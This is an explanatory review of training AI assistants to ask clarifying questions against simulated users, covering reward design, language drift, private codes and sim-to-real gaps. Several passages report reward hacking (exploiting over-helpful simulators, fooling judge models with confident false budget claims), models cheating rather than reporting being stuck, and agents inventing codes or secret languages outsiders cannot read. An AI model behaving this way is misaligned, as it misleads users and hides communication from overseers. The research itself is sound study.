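# Co-adaptation and exploitation when an assistant trains against a simulated human partner

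## Training an assistant to ask questions of a simulated user

An AI assistant is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out requests made in ordinary language. People leave details out of these requests, such as the budget for a weekend away. The assistant can guess the missing details or ask for them. Its *question-asking policy* is the rule it learns for when to ask, what to ask and when to answer. Many developers now train this policy by having the assistant practise on a *simulated user*, a second program, usually another language model, that plays the human in training conversations.

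The assistant learns whatever works on the simulated user, which may not work on people. If the simulated user also learns, the two may settle on ways of talking that nobody else shares. How much damage this does depends on how the training is run.

### The training loop

Suppose the training software draws a *hidden goal* and puts it in the simulated user's instructions, which the assistant never sees. The goal is a trip to Lisbon on the first weekend of May, for under 400 euros, with a hotel that a wheelchair can enter. The simulated user opens with an incomplete request, "Book me a trip to Lisbon for the first weekend of May." The assistant can either ask a question or answer by proposing a flight and a hotel. If it asks "What is your budget?", the simulator replies "Under 400 euros", and the assistant can again ask or answer. Once it answers, the conversation ends and the software computes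 a *reward*, a number that scores the outcome. In this example, the reward is the share of the two constraints missing from the opening request, budget and wheelchair access, that the booking meets.

Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to change the assistant's behaviour. A language model's replies are partly random, so the same request can lead to different conversations. Suppose the assistant makes four attempts. In the first it books at once and misses both constraints (reward 0). In the second it asks only about the budget (0.5). In the third it asks about seat preferences, then about the budget (0.5). In the fourth it asks about the budget and about access (1). The software subtracts the average, 0.5, from each reward, which leaves −0.5, 0, 0 and +0.5. It then adjusts the model so that the words of the fourth attempt become slightly more likely and those of the first slightly less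 likely. The model receives no instruction to ask about access. Because each score applies to a whole conversation, the unhelpful question about seats in the third attempt gets the same score as the useful one about the budget.

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, ran this loop on image generation. They had a language model split a very detailed description of a photograph into single details, hid between one and fifteen of them, and had the rest rewritten as a natural request. The simulated user had the full description and was instructed to answer only what the assistant asked. After the assistant wrote its final description, a second model, the judge, checked it for each hidden detail with yes-or-no questions such as "Is the car red?" The reward was the fraction of hidden details recovered. For each request, they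 ran 32 conversations and subtracted the group's average reward from each conversation's reward. A detail that anyone could guess from the request therefore earned little credit, because most of the 32 conversations recovered it.

When the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it could ask none, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so training had made it better at asking questions but not at guessing. Both results come from tests with the kind of simulated user the assistant had trained with. A trial with 76 people also favoured the trained assistant.

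The reward is based on an older idea from decision theory, the value of information. A question's value is the expected quality of the best result available after the reply, minus the quality of the best result available now. The question about access has a great deal of value, but the question about seats has almost none if the traveller would accept any seat.

### Why practise on a program

Reinforcement learning needs a lot of conversations. M R and colleagues used 8 requests per training step, 32 conversations per request and up to 300 steps, or as many as 76,800 conversations in one training run, while their trial with people had 456. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) adds safety to scale and cost as reasons for simulating users, since simulation spares people from dealing with a half-trained model.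 Simulators have also become much easier to build. According to *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), earlier simulators for recommender systems needed large amounts of user data and served only one form of recommendation, whereas a pretrained language model can play many kinds of user from a written instruction. Researchers also use simulated users to test assistants, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) presents them as a low-cost substitute for human testers.

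One can instead train the model to imitate examples of good questions, but this failed outright in at least one case. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) first trained a model on about 1,300 example conversations that contained clarifying questions. The resulting model never asked for clarification on their main test, which consisted of questions about financial tables. After reinforcement learning against a simulated user, it asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. The imitation stage was short and served only as a warm-up, so the result is only weak evidence of what more extensive imitation training could do.

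The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that leaving the user out of training is actively harmful. In its example, a model has run out of legitimate ideas partway through a programming task. It can report that it is stuck, or it can press on, cheating if necessary. If the training environment has no user, nobody receives the report and it earns no reward. Only pressing on can be rewarded, so over many such tasks the model learns never to stop. Adding a few simulated users may not fix this. If only short tasks reward stopping to report, the model learns to stop early or not at all. If different suppliers of training environments reward different ways of stopping, the model has no consistent rule to learn. The essay is openly speculative, and its author has no direct evidence about the environments that AI companies use.

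Some of what the argument predicts appears in tests. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed necessary details from exam-style questions and gave models a chance to ask for them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, both from 2025, gave an answer, they had obtained all the missing details only about 12% of the time. But a more ordinary explanation fits this result equally well. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, and hardly at all to decide whether they have enough information to answer. On either explanation, a model will not ask reliably unless it was rewarded for asking during training.

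### The first choices

A developer first has to choose a model to play the user. A *prompted simulator* is a general language model with instructions to play a user. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction*, say the instructions usually give a goal, such as exchanging a pair of shoes for a larger size, and a manner, such as being concise. A *fine-tuned simulator* is a model that developers have trained further on real people's messages to assistants. Suh and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots, to train a model to write the user's next message from a summary of the user's aim and the conversation so far. Prompted simulators are more common because they need no human data. They also tend to be more cooperative and better organised than people.

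Designs differ in whether the simulated user changes during training. Li and colleagues used a frozen one, GPT-4o with the true question in its instructions. Freezing the user keeps rewards comparable throughout training, but the assistant can exploit any oddity in it for just as long. *IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains both sides. In its telephone-sales task, the seller was rewarded mostly for the outcome of the call and the simulated customer for behaving realistically. *EAU* (2026) instead uses a supervising program that reads the training conversations and revises the simulated user as the assistant improves. The revisions are meant to address simulators' tendency to leak answers, stray from their instructions and give unreliable rewards.

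The reward itself can come from several places. Task success is the plainest: the final answer matches a known correct one, or the booking meets the constraints. It needs an answer key, and it arrives only at the end. For open-ended work such as writing, developers turn to a judge model. The judges of Suh and colleagues read the whole conversation along with the user's hidden aim and gave a mark from 0 to 10. Zhao and colleagues had their judge grade single turns against a list of the missing details:

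| The assistant's move in the Lisbon example | Reward under the scheme of Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Books before the last turn, without asking | −2 |
| "Is there anything else?" | −0.8 |
| "What is your budget?" | +0.8 |
| "What is your budget, and do you need step-free access?" | +1 |

On the last turn a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and yet another question −2.

A reward for information gained dispenses with such hand-set numbers. It takes a model's estimate of how probable the true goal is, before and after the exchange:

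reward = log P(goal | conversation with the question and reply) − log P(goal | conversation without them)

If the model gave the right booking a probability of 0.1 before the reply about the budget and 0.4 after it, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. A question that leaves the probability unchanged gets a reward of zero. Deng and colleagues averaged this quantity over the words of the goal and computed it with the same model they were training. Li and colleagues applied a similar formula to the correct answer but computed it with a frozen copy of the model, because they reasoned that a model that grades its own questions changes the grading as it learns. When they replaced the frozen copy with the model in training, the rate at which the assistant asked for clarification on ambiguous questions fell from 87% to 23%. Their information reward did not settle when to ask, so they added a bonus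 for asking on ambiguous questions and a penalty for asking on clear ones. Without this addition, the same rate fell to 17%.

Deng and colleagues compared the information reward with a judge that graded the quality of the questions. Models trained with either method completed 18.3% of retail tasks, the kind used in training. On airline tasks, which were new to the models, the one trained with the information reward completed 17.3%, compared with 8.0% for the one trained with the judge. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the difference amounts to four or five tasks and is only suggestive.

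### Exploitation, narrow coverage and co-adaptation

Information gained is a good measure of a question only if the reply depends on the question. Suppose the simulated traveller responds to "Is there anything else?" by reciting both the budget and the need for access. The assistant will learn to open every conversation that way and collect the full reward. A real traveller says "No, that's all" because they haven't foreseen that a hotel might have steps. Gaining reward through a trait of the simulator that people lack is called *exploitation*. The assistant's question is a *generic question*, which asks for anything more, whereas a *targeted question* asks for a named missing detail. Deng and colleagues warn that an over-helpful simulator can lead to this kind of exploitation, and they trained with a strict one that reveals information only when the question is specific and relevant.

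Generic questions do not always help. In an example from Li and colleagues, an untrained model asks for "more context" about a figure in a financial table, gets back a rephrased version of the original question, and answers wrongly. Their trained model asks which period the user means and gets the figure right. What the assistant can exploit therefore depends on the simulator. Lin and Tomlin expect reinforcement learning to exploit any unrealistic trait it can find in the simulator. They expect that, with enough training, it will also find wordings that coerce the simulator into cooperating where a person would refuse.

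*Narrow coverage* can also make an assistant do worse with real people than in training, even if it hasn't exploited the simulator. Suppose every simulated traveller replied in full sentences and knew their budget. The assistant would learn to ask sound questions, but not what to do when a real traveller answers, "not sure, what do people usually pay?" Suh and colleagues attribute the weak results of their prompted simulators partly to this problem, because the simulators were so predictable that the assistant saw only a small part of the range of human behaviour.

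Both faults show up as a *transfer gap*, the reward with the training partner minus the reward with the partners met in use. Wang and colleagues call this difference "static-counterpart mismatch" and attribute it to exploitation. In a bargaining game, one of their models that had trained against a frozen partner reached a deal with that partner in 86.5% of games, but with an unfamiliar model in only 43.1%. The gap alone doesn't show the cause, because a model that exploited nothing but had never met the new partner's style would produce the same figures. Distinguishing exploitation from unfamiliarity requires examining what the policy does and whether it still succeeds when the suspect trait is removed from the simulator.

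In *co-adaptation*, both partners learn, adjusting to each other until they work better together than either does with anyone else. If the simulated traveller learns too, the pair might come to use "Any preferences?" as a request for the budget and "Anything special?" as a request for access needs. These would be *conventions*, ways of communicating that are as good as many others but work only if both sides use them. In exploitation, only the assistant learns, and it finds a weakness in a fixed simulator.

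An assistant might also learn to fool the judge model, for example by writing a long, confident itinerary that says "within your budget" whatever the fare. A more lifelike simulated user would not fix this, because the fault is in the marking. Suh and colleagues guarded against it by testing on real-world tasks with judge models that were not used in training. That separation is harder to keep when one frozen model both simulates the user and gives the marks, as in the work of Zhao and colleagues, although they did check the final verdicts with other judges.

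### Three kinds of language drift

Training can also change the assistant's language. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) describe *language drift*, in which dialogue models that train only for task completion slowly lose the grammar and meanings of the human language they started from. The usual classification of this drift comes from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. In that paper, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) studied a game in which a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener must pick the right one.

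Drift in form is the easiest to see. One speaker in the study, trained on reward without any constraint, produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. In drift of meaning, the sentence stays grammatical but a word changes its reference. Another speaker wrote that a tent was in the tree, using "tree" to mean the ground. In drift of use, the sentence stays both grammatical and true but takes on an additional meaning. A speaker described a scene with "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess which one was meant. The listener that had trained with the speaker chose correctly because the sentence had come to signal something more to it, perhaps the colour of the hat or just the brightness of the image.

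To isolate drift in use, Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the picture, which rules out bad grammar and false statements. When training adjusted only the part of the speaker that chose the caption, its partner picked the right picture 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When training also adjusted the image-processing parts of both speaker and listener, the partner's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The shift is modest, but no check on the captions' fluency or truth would have caught it. Such checks have limits even for drift in meaning. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), a reward for sentences that a language model rates as probable reduced drift somewhat but did not preserve what the words referred to. The most common restraint is the KL penalty, which reduces the assistant's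 reward for moving away from its starting model.

Freezing the listener does not entirely remove the problem either. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained one of their better speakers against a fixed listener, it succeeded 93% of the time with that listener and 86% of the time with people. Co-adaptation cannot explain this gap, because only the speaker changed. The speaker may have exploited interpretations peculiar to that listener while still producing perfectly good English.

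## When both partners learn: private codes and conventions

A frozen simulated user stays equally easy to exploit throughout training, so a developer may want it to learn too. In the simplest version, both sides receive the same reward whenever a conversation succeeds. This reward measures how well they understand each other. But two partners can usually reach perfect understanding in many ways, and people share only one of them. If the pair settles on another, it has developed a *private code*, a convention that arises in training and that outsiders cannot read. Researchers call this an emergent protocol.

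### A game with six perfect codes

The simplest example is the signalling game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A speaker sees a ball, a cup or a key and sends one of three words, "ball", "cup" or "key". A listener receives the word and picks an object. Both get a reward of 1 if the listener picks the object the speaker saw and 0 otherwise.

Suppose neither program knows English and both start by choosing at random. The speaker sees the ball and happens to send "cup", and the listener happens to pick the ball. Both receive the reward, so training makes the speaker more likely to send "cup" for the ball and the listener more likely to pick the ball on receiving "cup". Each success makes another like it more likely, and these pairings strengthen until each object has its own word.

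A code is perfect if no two objects share a word. There are three words to choose from for the ball, two for the cup and one for the key, which makes 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 perfect codes:

| Word for the ball | Word for the cup | Word for the key | Success with the training partner | Success with an English speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | cup | key | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ball | key | cup | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
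| cup | ball | key | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| key | cup | ball | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| cup | key | ball | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| key | ball | cup | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

If all six codes are equally likely, the speaker succeeds with an English-speaking listener 6 times out of 18, or one time in three. The same rate holds for a speaker and a listener from any two pairs that trained apart, because whichever code the listener uses, the six possible speaker codes match it in 6 of the 18 cases. A listener who ignored the words and guessed would do just as well. The transfer gap is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds of the reward. With ten objects there are 3,628,800 perfect codes, and a speaker and listener who trained apart succeed one time in ten.

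All six codes earn the maximum reward, so further training on that reward will never move a pair from one of the other five to English. Something else has to select English, such as a starting model that already uses it, an extra reward for human-like language, or a partner that uses English and does not change. The best argument for freezing the simulated user is that, with a listener frozen on English, only the code in the first row of the table earns full reward.

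### Bots that started without a language

In 2017 several groups reported that programs trained together from scratch had developed languages that people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, examined how far such results depended on the set-up. Their world had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or solid. An answering bot saw one object, and an asking bot had two rounds to find out two of its attributes. In each round, each bot sent one symbol, which initially had no meaning. Both bots received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −10 for a wrong one. They trained on 80% of the objects and were then tested on the rest.

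| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Answering bot remembers the first round | Correct on training objects | Correct on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% |

When each bot had 64 symbols, the answering bot mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols, so the code didn't cover new objects.

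The bots did not develop a human-like code in the second setting, although its vocabulary seems as if it should force one, with three question symbols to match the three attributes and twelve answer symbols to match their twelve values. The asking bot conveyed its whole task with the first symbol, for example X for style and shape in either order, and its second symbol added nothing. The answering bot then used its two symbols jointly to identify one of the sixteen possible pairs of values, so its second symbol had no meaning without the first.

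Kottur and colleagues then cut the number of answer symbols to four and erased the answering bot's memory between rounds, so that it could not tell the first question from the second. Single symbols acquired stable meanings only after these changes. For example, the questioning bot used Y to ask for the shape, and the answer 2 to that question always meant a square.

Even this code resembled human language only in its structure. There are 6 ways to assign three question symbols to three attributes, and 24 ways to assign four answer symbols to the values of each attribute. That makes 6 × 24 × 24 × 24 = 82,944 equally orderly and equally good codes, and a person would need a dictionary for the one the bots picked. An outsider may be unable to read a code even when accuracy on new objects shows that it extends to new cases.

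Later work has qualified the first half of this result. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, describes experiments supporting the hypothesis that invented languages extend to new cases on their own when the bots encounter a large enough variety of inputs. The poor scores in the first two settings may therefore partly reflect the small size of the 64-object world. However, more variety gives the bots no reason to choose the human code over others that work equally well.

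### Bots that started with English

An assistant built on a language model doesn't start from meaningless symbols, so experiments that began with human language are closer to its situation. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first trained two bots to imitate human conversations about 68,000 photographs. The bots then played a guessing game. The answering bot saw a photograph, while the asking bot saw only a one-sentence caption and asked ten questions. After each answer, the asking bot estimated the photograph's visual features, and both bots received a reward equal to the improvement in that estimate. Training switched from imitation to reward gradually, starting with only the last round, then the last two, and so on.

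Training the two bots together raised the rank of the right photograph among about 9,500 by more than three percentile points over imitation alone. It also worked better than keeping one of the bots frozen. The asking bot shifted from the questions people ask towards questions its partner answered well. This co-adaptation was mild and left the English readable. People who read the dialogues and then looked for the photograph among 16 ranked it 2.73 on average, compared with 3.70 for dialogues between bots trained only by imitation.

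In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) replaced the asking bot with people, for 280 games with each version of the answering bot. People needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the imitation-trained version and 7.19 with the jointly trained one, a difference well within chance. When bots played each other, however, joint training had reduced the average from 5.6 to 4.7.

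The same study's other figures suggest a simpler explanation for this result than a private code. The jointly trained asking bot needed 4.7 guesses with either answering bot. If it had shared a private code with its training partner, it should have needed fewer guesses with that partner. Almost all of the improvement came from the asking bot, and the study did not pair that bot with people.

A clearer warning comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), in which two programs negotiated over how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each program had its own hidden values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree. The programs first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. When both then trained to score points, their language diverged from human language. The paper reports this in one sentence, without figures,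 but Lewis and colleagues designed the training around it. They froze one program after this imitation stage and trained only the other, adding one update that imitated human dialogue after every four updates for reward.

Freezing the partner prevented a private code but left room for exploitation. The trained program continued to write mostly fluent English, but its gain did not carry over to people. Its average score against the frozen partner rose from 5.4 to 7.1. Against people it scored 4.3, compared with 4.7 for the version trained only by imitation, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. The trained program tended to repeat the same demand in new words. The frozen partner gave in to this more readily than people did, and people often walked away without a deal.

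### A private code with a frozen partner

*Dialog without Dialog Data* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2020) showed that freezing the partner does not always protect the language either. The program that asked questions first learned to imitate single questions people had asked about photographs. It then trained on a guessing game with several rounds, where the program answering it never changed and the only reward was for picking the right photograph.

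With nine photographs and nine questions, this training raised the asking program's accuracy from 18% to 78%, but its questions turned to gibberish. Their perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model trained on human questions, rose from 2.7 to 40.7.

A frozen partner permits this because it answers every question, even a garbled one, and the answer can still depend on the photograph. The asking program has one part that writes questions and another that interprets the answers. Both parts were learning, so a "yes" to a particular string of nonsense could acquire a meaning that they shared. Cogswell and colleagues point to the answering program's errors. When its answers carried information that made no sense in English, the asking program could use that information only by departing from English.

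Their remedy separates the choice of what to ask from the choice of words. A planner picks one of a limited set of internal codes, and a speaker turns the code into a question. During the guessing game, the planner learns and the speaker stays fixed. In the game with nine photographs, this version kept its perplexity at 2.6 but reached only 53% accuracy, so gibberish worked better there with the program that answered it. On photographs of birds, however, the version with fixed wording reached 74% and the drifting one 38%.

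When people answered the questions, the program with fixed wording found the right photograph 69% of the time, compared with 45% for the program whose wording drifted and 23% for the one without any training on the game. Cogswell and colleagues removed their changes one at a time and found that freezing the speaker played only a minor part in the improvement. A pretraining method that limited how much information could pass from the planner to the speaker probably mattered more.

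By 2020 it was clear that keeping one partner fixed is not always necessary to prevent language drift, and not always enough. This qualified the 2017 conclusion that language drifts when both partners learn and survives when one stays fixed. The bots of Das and colleagues were trained jointly, but their language stayed readable after careful pretraining and a gradual switch to reward. In another case, a single learner drifted away from English even though its partner was frozen. Meanwhile, research on translation games turned to ways of countering drift.

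### Conventions in the theory of assistance

The problem also appears in the theory of how a machine should help a person whose goal it does not know. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. Later papers call these assistance games. Training an assistant with a simulated user that has a hidden goal is one example.

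The best joint solution is the pair of human and robot policies with the highest expected reward. In that solution, the human acts partly to inform the robot, and the robot interprets each action accordingly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what an action reveals depends on the human's entire policy, because the robot must consider what the human would have done with a different goal.

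The Lisbon booking shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that one traveller in ten needs step-free access and that every question costs a little reward. Joint training might find a thrifty solution in which the simulated user begins with "Please" if it needs access and leaves the word out if it doesn't. The assistant then never has to ask. Its inference follows Bayes' rule:

P(access | "Please") = P("Please" | access) × P(access) / P("Please")

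With the simulated user this gives 1 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, so the assistant can be certain. Suppose half of all real travellers write "Please", whatever they need. The correct value is then 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.1, and the word carries no information about access. The assistant still treats it as proof that the traveller needs step-free access. Half of the travellers who use a wheelchair don't write "Please", so they end up in a hotel with steps, and the assistant never asks them what they need. Both policies are optimal for the pair that trained together, but real travellers never learned the code.

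*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that learn policies for both the human and the assistant, and measures them against a fixed fraction of the reward earned by the best pair of policies. The performance guarantee applies to a person only to the extent that the person follows the learned human policy.

One way to avoid private conventions is to hold the human policy H fixed and look for the assistant's *best response*, the policy R that makes J(H, R) largest for that H. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines the assistant's task this way for a building game with about 10^400 possible goals, whereas most earlier work had about ten adjustable features or fewer. A best response contains no convention that the fixed human policy lacks, but it helps real people only if that policy resembles how they behave.

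People can also learn a machine's conventions. *Communicating Robot Conventions through Shared Autonomy* (2022) considers a person who uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a notepad or a marker. The robot doesn't know which object the person wants, and the person doesn't know which movement the robot treats as a request for it. Treating this as an assistance game gives the robot a reason to reveal its convention. People could plausibly learn the conventions of a machine they use every day, but this is much less plausible with an assistant that can ask only two questions before booking a trip.

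### An assistant trained with a simulated principal

*Training an Interactive Helper* (2019) shows that such conventions can arise even without words. A program that knew which kind of object to collect trained together with a helper that didn't. Alone, the first program earned 5.99 of 10 possible points with about 29 actions per episode. With the helper, the pair earned 9.29, and the first program took only about 4 actions. If the first object to appear was of the wrong kind, the program stood still, and the helper took this as a signal to collect the other kind. A person who takes over from the simulated partner may stand still for many other reasons, so the helper could misread them.

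Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, tested such an assistant with people. They trained it together with a *principal*, a simulated human that knew the task. The two had no channel for messages and could only move around and watch each other. Woodward and colleagues hoped that this restriction would lead to behaviour that people understand, since walking towards a lemon shows an interest in lemons in a way that the symbol Y does not.

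In one experiment, the pair developed a question and an answer that no one had programmed. The assistant knew the target in half of the episodes, so the principal could not tell whether it needed help. When the assistant needed help, it asked by moving to where the principal could see it. The principal answered by taking a step closer if the object was worth collecting.

In the test with people, the assistant had to help a participant collect either lemons or plums on a small grid. Each correct fruit scored one point, and each wrong one scored minus one. Ten participants each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone, and each participant's assistant came from a different training run.

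| Who knew the target fruit | Average score alone | Average score with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated principal | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| People | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The transfer gap is 0.4 points, and the assistant kept more than half of its benefit when people replaced the principal. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant wrongly inferred which fruit the person wanted it to collect. Without those games, the average was 4.7, level with the trained pair's. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the assistant coordinated with people as well as with the principal, apart from these errors, which they attribute to co-adaptation.

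The comparison is a little generous because it removes failures only on the human side. The misreadings could also come from narrow coverage, if people moved in ways the principal never had. Better evidence for conventions comes from another of their experiments, in which each trained pair tended to open by moving in the same direction, but that direction varied between training runs. Woodward and colleagues say this made partners from different runs less compatible, though they give no scores for such mixed pairs. They suggest training each assistant with a population of partners.

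### Models that already speak fluently

Almost all of these programs were small networks, and even those with some English had learned it from a narrow set of dialogues or questions. Current language models are far more fluent. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether models that handle both text and images, among them GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, can still depart from human language. One model described one of ten pictures, and another tried to identify it. The study did not train the models, so any codes that appeared came from the instructions and the rules of the game.

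In the simplest condition, the speaker was asked only to describe the picture within a length limit. With one word allowed, GPT-4o made up a new word for 46% of flags, 14% of everyday photographs and 64% of geometric scenes, while Qwen2-VL made up none. With three words allowed, made-up words almost disappeared. Some of the invented words, such as "Surfdog", are clear to anyone, but "blorple" is not. The models were not told to invent words in this condition, only to keep the description very short. A developer who subtracts reward for every word an assistant writes applies similar pressure through training.

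In two further conditions, the instructions did ask for a new language, either a concise one or one that an observer could not follow, and the models complied. Fifteen people then tried to identify flags from GPT-4o's descriptions. They succeeded 85% of the time with ordinary language of up to five words, compared with 10% expected from guessing. Their success rate was 43% with a single word of the concise language and 31% with the secret one.

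These results show that fluent models can produce and use a private code on request, but not that training for task reward would lead them to one. On that question, Carmeli and colleagues cite other research. Vaduguru and colleagues (2025) found that fluent models developed efficient conventions over repeated games, but only when optimised for short messages as well as success. Mathew and colleagues (2024) found that hidden signalling between language models emerged as a by-product of optimisation. Private codes may therefore emerge in training even when the models start out fluent, but there is still no direct evidence from assistants that learn to ask questions.

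In part of the secret-language condition, the receiver never saw the speaker's code and had to invent its own from the same pictures. Two partners in this position do no better than chance in the signalling game. In this experiment, the receiver picked the right flag between 59% and 71% of the time, depending on the model, when both partners were copies of the same model, and between 18% and 48% of the time when the receiver was a different model. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice among equally good codes. An assistant that trains against a copy of its own starting model may therefore share conventions with its simulated user before training begins, and freezing the simulated user would leave those conventions in place.

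## How simulated users differ from people

A frozen simulated user still differs from a person, and an assistant could exploit each difference. Whether it learns to do so depends on the reward and the length of training. Researchers have mostly measured these differences with assistants that never trained on the simulator, so their results show only what a policy could exploit.

### People in the simulator's place

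The most direct test replaces the simulator with people. In τ-bench, a common benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model plays an airline or online-shop customer and follows written instructions, such as to return an air purifier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer instead. They ran all 165 tasks three times with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and compared the people with 31 simulators.

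Their index averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how the customer expresses doubt and asks for clarification, and how the customer reacts to errors. The other two compare how often the agent succeeds and how customers rate it afterwards. Each behaviour score averages several simple measures. If a measure is M for the simulator and H for people, then

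score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a score of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a score of 7.

On the overall index, one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most of the general-purpose models made the tasks easier for the agent than people did.

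*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found less uniform results. The study gave 18 of the shop tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with GPT-4o as the agent. The tasks covered six levels of difficulty, from those the agent had never solved in five runs with a simulated customer to those it had always solved. Its average success rate was therefore 50% with the simulator, compared with 45.2% with Americans. The difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. The agent solved 30.8% of the tasks it had never solved with the simulator, but only 39.0% of those it had solved three times in five. The average error across the levels was 15.1 percentage points. Some of this error is due to chance, since a task that failed five times through bad luck would probably do better on a rerun with the same simulator.

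The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often.

The people in both studies are an imperfect standard for comparison because they were paid to pursue goals that weren't their own. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. Some participants may have misread instructions that a real customer would not have needed.

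### The traits a policy could exploit

Simulated users tend to disclose information early. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, an agent asked one customer for a name and postcode. The person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish the task, while GPT-4o replied in full sentences and finished in three. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini put 43% of its words into its first two messages, compared with 32% for people, although shorter conversations automatically raise that share. The problem looks more severe in *TRACER* (2026), a study of customer-service simulators, where 78% to 87% of samples from prompted Gemini and Doubao models showed "information overload".

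Simulated users are also more cooperative than people. GPT-4o, playing the user, changed its approach or proposed an alternative in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. In one airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong reservation. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised, asked for help and suggested what the agent could do next. Zhou and colleagues counted these changes and proposals by matching words across whole conversations, so the percentages describe how users behave in general, not specifically how they respond to mistakes.

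It is less clear whether simulated users accept wrong answers more readily than people do. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing simulators confirmed something without any basis in 6.5% to 8.0% of shop conversations, but it had no human rate for comparison. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found the opposite tendency in a different setting. It used 1,777 real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated, and compared the user's real reply with a simulator's.

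Among users who replied, real ones pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. Its reaction depended mostly on whether the assistant was right, as assessed by a judge model:

| What the assistant did | Judge's view of the assistant's position | Real users pushed back | GPT-6 Luna pushed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | Correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
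| Challenged the user | Incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user | Correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsed the user | Incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user claimed that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulator, which was supposed to be playing that user, explained why the argument was wrong.

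This suggests that the simulator knows too much, though the evidence has weaknesses. The judge belongs to the same model family as the simulator, and a second judge agreed with it only moderately about what was correct. When challenged, Luna also often restated its request ("I meant ..."), and the main count leaves these restatements out. Including the ones that amount to insistence shrinks the difference from real users by a third to just over half.

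The two findings about wrong answers may be compatible, because a language model can spot a false claim about physics from its own knowledge but must check its instructions to notice that a booking breaks the traveller's budget. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" Is Not Enough*, attribute the excess knowledge to developers optimising language models to be helpful assistants rather than to think like plausible people.

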